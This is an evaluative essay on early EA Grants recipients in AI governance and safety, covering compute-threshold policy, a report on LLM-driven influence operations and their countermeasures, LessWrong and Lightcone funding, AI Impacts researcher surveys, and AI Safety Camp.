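In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had introduced training compute as a measure of AI in the US, but other laws still use the measure. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The duties for such models began to apply in August 2025. California adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a law on frontier AI in September 2025.

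The policy of denying chips to rivals has been less stable. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the earlier rules allowed, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The supply chain was still concentrated enough for the US to control such sales, but the government had changed its mind about how much to restrict them. The 2024 argument shows that governments can control compute, but not that they will continue to want to.

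A 2026 study by the AI Security Institute gives newer evidence on how quickly capabilities spread. It compared the cyber abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. The Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

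If other dangerous abilities spread at a similar rate, governments that monitor only frontier models have around half a year to prepare before anyone can download a comparable model. This makes the plan to build defences first more urgent but harder to carry out. The gap does not show that export controls failed, because it might have been smaller without them. The comparison also covers only cyber abilities.

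MATS's *Girish Sastry*, a profile from an AI safety research training program, now describes Sastry as an independent researcher interested in technical approaches to policy goals. This suggests the self-study was useful even though Sastry left the planned path, since proposals for chip licences and limits on networking require an understanding of how developers train models. But Sastry could have learned this at OpenAI, and no evidence separates the effect of a few months' study in 2017 from that of the job.

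### Gentzel and automated propaganda

Gentzel's grant was for risk modelling and policy writing at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank. He planned to base his self-study partly on a reading list by 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation.

He and Sastry overlapped at OpenAI, and both listed it as their affiliation on a six-author report about propaganda written by language models. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) drew on a workshop held in October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive attempt to sway a target audience's opinions.

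The report considers how language models might change the actors, behaviour and content of such operations. Cheaper writing lets more groups run them, including those that could not afford a staff of writers. It also makes new tactics practical, such as a chatbot that argues with each target individually. Models can improve the content too, by writing fluently in a language the propagandist speaks badly. They can also word each message differently, which makes campaigns harder to find because platforms often look for repeated text.

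To find places to intervene, Goldstein and colleagues follow the steps between a model and a changed mind. Somebody has to build a capable model, the propagandist has to get access to it, the output has to reach people, and those people have to believe it. Each step suggests different countermeasures:

| Step | Example of a countermeasure |
|---|---|
| Building the model | Governments restrict access to AI hardware |
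| Getting access | Developers tighten their rules on who may use a model and how |
| Spreading the content | Platforms ask for proof that an account belongs to a person |
| Forming beliefs | Schools and governments teach media literacy |

The paper assesses countermeasures by technical feasibility, social feasibility, likely impact and possible harm. None looks sufficient alone. Proof of personhood, for example, could make bot accounts rarer but would endanger people who need to stay anonymous. The framework helps identify gaps in a policy, but the value of all four kinds of countermeasure depends on how much propaganda changes people's minds, which the framework does not measure. Researchers have since begun to measure this. The AI Security Institute, where Leung was chief technology officer, has run large experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive.

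Gentzel has also worked for the US government, as an analyst in a Defense Department innovation group and as a director of research and analysis at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, according to Longview Philanthropy (*Matthew Gentzel*). Congress created the commission in 2018, and Leung's thesis cites it as a sign of growing American concern about China's progress in AI.

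Matthew Gentzel is now a grantmaker working on nuclear weapons policy at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and he helps manage its nuclear fund. According to the MATS page *Matthew Gentzel*, about half of his grantmaking budget goes to nuclear risks involving AI and other new technologies. For instance, AI could help a country find and target an enemy's weapons, and a government that merely expects a rival to gain this ability might act more dangerously in a crisis.

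Gentzel's later work is close to what CEA funded in 2017, which was work on catastrophic risk and strategy, although AI later became a larger part of it. Gentzel's career is therefore reasonable evidence that CEA picked someone who stayed in the field, but weak evidence that the grant drew anyone into AI governance.

### Tse and Concordia AI

Tse hoped the research CEA funded would help others in China enter the field, and later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance. It advises Chinese AI developers and explains Chinese safety work to foreign readers, notably in its *State of AI Safety in China* reports, which began in 2023. In July 2025, Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a leading state-backed research institute, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI. The framework suggests how developers can identify severe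 risks, set limits in advance and decide what to do when a model approaches those limits.

Concordia AI grew out of the same broad interest in bringing ideas about risk into China, but the £662 grant did not pay for it. That sum would barely cover a return flight and a few weeks of modest expenses. At most, the research may have helped Tse learn how Chinese audiences respond to ideas from the EA movement, though this is speculation.

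### Governance grants from the later rounds

Little is known about grantees funded after 2017 because CEA stopped publishing their names. The researcher it paid to move from political science into AI politics and strategy remains anonymous, and CEA did not give the amount. In the 2018 announcement that mentions this grant, CEA wrote that a project could succeed by doing any one of three things, which were achieving something directly, giving the grantee skills or experience, or producing useful knowledge. By that standard, a career-change grant could succeed without leading to any publications, and outsiders can't judge this one without knowing who received it.

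CEA probably also funded the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group in the UK Parliament with close ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. This grant is less certain than the others here because it is not among the examples in the 2018 announcement, and the evidence for it comes from the same community member's analysis of EA funding that preserved the 2017 list. The group encouraged politicians to think about the long term, and AI was only one of several risks it covered, so the grant supported long-term policymaking in general unless CEA earmarked the money for AI.

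## What became of the projects: LessWrong, AI Impacts and those funded later?

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace received £63,975 between them in 2017, mostly to rebuild LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had started the site in 2009 as a place to discuss human reasoning. Many of its best writers had since left, and the grants were partly meant to win them back.

### Was £60,000 too much for a forum?

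One reader commented on the Centre for Effective Altruism's review of the round that £60,000 sounded like "a really large amount" and struggled to imagine what Habryka would spend it on. Another thought the work could easily take one or two person-years. LessWrong had dozens of features that weren't available off the shelf, and even the simpler EA Forum had taken a couple of months to start.

According to someone working on the new site, the old LessWrong ran on a modified copy of Reddit's code, which had taken at least ten person-years to write. The new team was writing its code from scratch. It had put in about one person-year so far and had built less than half of the features it wanted. The features it wanted included a voting system that gives more weight to people whom other users trust, and "sequences", which group posts to be read in order. The team also had to interview writers and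 set standards for discussion.

On the second reader's estimate, Habryka's £58,825 comes to roughly £29,000 to £59,000 per person-year. That is cheap for software development, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where the project was based. The exchange was mostly about the site's cost, though, and a low cost would not justify funding the site if nobody needed it.

### From a forum to Lightcone Infrastructure

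The new LessWrong site opened to the public in September 2017 and replaced the old one the following year. In 2018 the team launched the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers that runs on the same code and shares its posts with LessWrong. CEA, which had funded the project, also rebuilt its EA Forum on that code.

The Alignment Forum was meant to make the field less dependent on private conversations. The team estimated that in 2017 a newcomer relying on public material needed more than 200 hours to get to grips with alignment, if it was possible at all, and that 20 to 30 hours with the best posts was enough by 2020. DeepMind's Rohin Shah wrote that year that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

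The team first worked under the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. It later became a separate nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka runs. Lightcone also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and designs websites for other people's work on AI. It built the site for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The site had about 5 million visitors that year. Habryka gives Lightcone around 30% of the credit for the impact of *AI 2027*. He thinks the scenario's timelines were too short.

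LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views in 2025, with almost twice as many users as in earlier years. Some of the growth came from chatbots recommending the site. Chatbots also wrote many of the posts people submitted, and moderators had to sort through these to find the human newcomers. The team spent about eight staff-months that year moving the site's code to a new framework, a large share of the one or two person-years that had seemed like so much work in 2017.

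### Who has paid for it since

CEA's two grants, worth about $83,000, soon became a small part of LessWrong's funding. Open Philanthropy gave LessWrong $300,000 in 2020. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) lists another $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory projects, plus a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Open Philanthropy's main donor has since stopped funding this area, and Lightcone now relies mostly on private individuals.

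In 2025 it needed $3.1 million in donations:

| Use | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lighthaven's costs of $3.6 million, less $3.2 million in revenue | $0.4 million |
| LessWrong and other projects | $1.7 million |
| Mortgage interest on Lighthaven postponed from 2024 | $1.0 million |

Lightcone Infrastructure needed about $2 million for 2026, and Habryka expected to close the organisation if it raised less than $1.4 million. Lightcone's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155 in donations, so it seems to have narrowly passed that minimum.

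Habryka estimated that ads on LessWrong would bring in about $40,000 a year, too little to replace donations, as the site costs more than $1 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, still supports Lightcone but pays only half of what its advisers recommend. The other half goes towards repaying an advance from Tallinn that helped Lightcone pay for a settlement with the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

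### Has LessWrong's influence been good?

Open Philanthropy has surveyed people doing promising work on global catastrophic risks about what had influenced them. In the 2020 survey of about 200 people, LessWrong cost $46 per unit of estimated impact, compared with $223 for CEA and its forum. In 2023, about 40 of some 350 respondents placed LessWrong, not counting Yudkowsky's own writing, among their four most important influences, while about 125 placed 80,000 Hours among theirs.

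These figures are decent evidence that LessWrong helped people enter the field, but little evidence about whether it also did harm. Open Philanthropy chose respondents whose work it already valued, so it would mostly have missed anyone whom the site put off or misled. One of its grantmakers, who thought LessWrong had been strongly positive, pointed this out and added that the same discussions might have happened elsewhere without it, perhaps on a better platform.

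The site's influence on AI companies is harder to judge. Habryka believes LessWrong's ideas have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest developers. But someone who reads that AI will transform the world may decide to build it first. One critic urged people not to donate, arguing that Lightcone helps people whose work endangers humanity, and cited an event at Lighthaven where OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke. The critic also argued that running LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends.

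In reply to the broader worry, Habryka says he thinks Lightcone has affected how the world is dealing with advanced AI "probably for the better", but accepts that this is very hard to know. I put more weight on the narrower claim that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum made alignment research easier to learn and discuss, because researchers can report that from experience. Whether the companies would have been more or less careful without the site is mostly guesswork.

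### AI Impacts and the unnamed employee

Katja Grace's grant paid for a part-time employee at AI Impacts, a research project on how AI is likely to develop, but CEA did not name the employee, so no particular piece of research can be credited to the grant. The employee may have been Tegan McCaslin, who had recently left AI Impacts when she received $30,000 for independent forecasting research, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on that round of grants. But the report does not identify who had paid for her earlier job.

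AI Impacts is best known for its surveys of AI researchers. CEA did not fund the first, which Grace and her colleagues ran in 2016 with 352 respondents. They published the results in May 2017, a month before EA Grants opened. The next two surveys were in 2022 and 2023, long after a one-year grant would have run out. The grant could have contributed to those only by helping to keep the organisation going.

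### What AI researchers predicted in 2023

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts contacted people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. It received 2,778 responses, a response rate of 15%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The researchers asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to assume that science continued without major disruption. Some respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years. The researchers fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

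Other respondents answered a similar question about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecasts were very different:

| Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

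It is strange that the forecast for occupations, 2116, is 69 years later than the one for tasks, 2047. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Perhaps people think of a job as more than its tasks, or imagine different obstacles when they hear the word "occupation". Anyone who quotes 2047 as the researchers' forecast should mention 2116 as well. People also tend to give later forecasts when asked how likely something is by a fixed date than when asked for a year.

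The effect is smaller for the questions about catastrophe. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, although this narrower event cannot be more likely. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

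### Can these numbers be trusted?

Critics have focused on the 85% who didn't respond. Researchers who worry about AI, or expect it to advance quickly, may be more willing to answer a survey about its future. AI Impacts tried to limit this bias by paying participants and revealing little about the questions in advance, which should reduce it but can't rule it out.

In the extreme case where everyone who ignored the survey would have put the chance of extinction below 10%, the share of researchers at or above 10% would fall from at least 38% to about 6%. The true figure is probably much closer to the survey's, since people ignore surveys for many ordinary reasons, but the claim that "a third or more of AI researchers" hold this view is less certain than one would expect from the sample size.

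A larger problem is that AI researchers may not be good at forecasting AI. The date by which they gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. Their forecasts still seem to have been too slow in some areas. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, or download and fine-tune a language model by itself. Coding agents could do this kind of work by late 2026. The gap is much wider in mathematics, where AI took about three years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal. The respondents had given even odds of this within about 22 years.

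None of this settles the 2047 forecast, because high-level machine intelligence includes every physical task, and progress in software and mathematics is weaker evidence about physical work such as plumbing. The surveys are more useful as a record of what researchers believed and how fast their beliefs changed than as predictions of when the technology will arrive.

### Lagerros and forecasting for AI researchers

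Jacob Lagerros, a later grantee, told the Long-Term Future Fund that EA Grants had paid him a half-time salary to build a private forecasting platform, and that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports researchers, had covered direct expenses. AI safety and policy researchers would send in questions, and people with a good record of calibrated predictions would answer them. This was meant to save the researchers time and give newcomers something useful to do.

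Lagerros left a master's degree to work on the platform full time. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund announced a $27,000 grant for his living costs and travel. By then he was working with Ben Goldhaber and the prediction site Metaculus on a private version of the site for questions about AI. Lagerros later joined the LessWrong team.

Oliver Habryka, who had become a manager of the fund less than two years after receiving his own EA Grant, recommended the $27,000. He did not assess the project in detail, because two other organisations had already looked into it and Lagerros had applied only after logistical problems with other grantmakers. The fund did not name these grantmakers. *Update on CEA's EA Grants Program* (Ross, 2019) describes late payments, which make EA Grants an obvious candidate but do not show that it was responsible here.

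The half-time salary seems to have helped start the project, since Lagerros later committed to it full time. It is less clear how much the platform helped AI researchers. Habryka himself warned that people often build good forecasting tools and then struggle to get anybody to use them.

### Did EA Grants fund AI Safety Camp?

AI Safety Camp puts people who want to try alignment research into small teams to work on a project. Its first edition took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018 and cost €11,572. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave €2,961, about a quarter of the total, but the organisers' accounts do not show that the money came from EA Grants. CEA had other ways to support projects, so this donation doesn't belong on the list of EA Grants without further evidence.

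The camp had 20 participants in five teams. Within weeks, one team had received money from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano to continue its work, and at least two participants had decided to move towards careers in AI safety. Many of the others had made that decision before they came.

The organisers applied to the Centre for Effective Altruism for an EA Grant to fund the second camp, near Prague that October. There is no public sign of whether they got it. A commenter asked why a research camp should use money from the EA movement when universities and public funders already supported research. One of the people involved replied that public grants would take much longer to win, partly because the camp had no academic institution behind it, and that Open Philanthropy was too big to spend time on such small sums. CEA had set up EA Grants to fill this gap.

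EA Grants also considered funding the third camp, held in Madrid in 2019. Nicole Ross discussed it with Habryka, and they agreed that the Long-Term Future Fund should make the $25,000 grant instead. Ross worried that a bad experience at the camp could drive talented people away from AI safety, and that the organisers might need help handling a problem as serious as sexual harassment. In AI Safety Camp's records, an experienced researcher judges the Madrid camp "on the edge of fundable", though the organisers thought it was probably their worst-organised camp.

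The camp moved online in 2020 and grew a great deal. Its tenth edition, in 2025, had 156 team members working on 31 projects. Money remained tight. The camp estimated that it could run 25 projects in the next edition for another $40,000, but would need $300,000 to pay stipends for 40.
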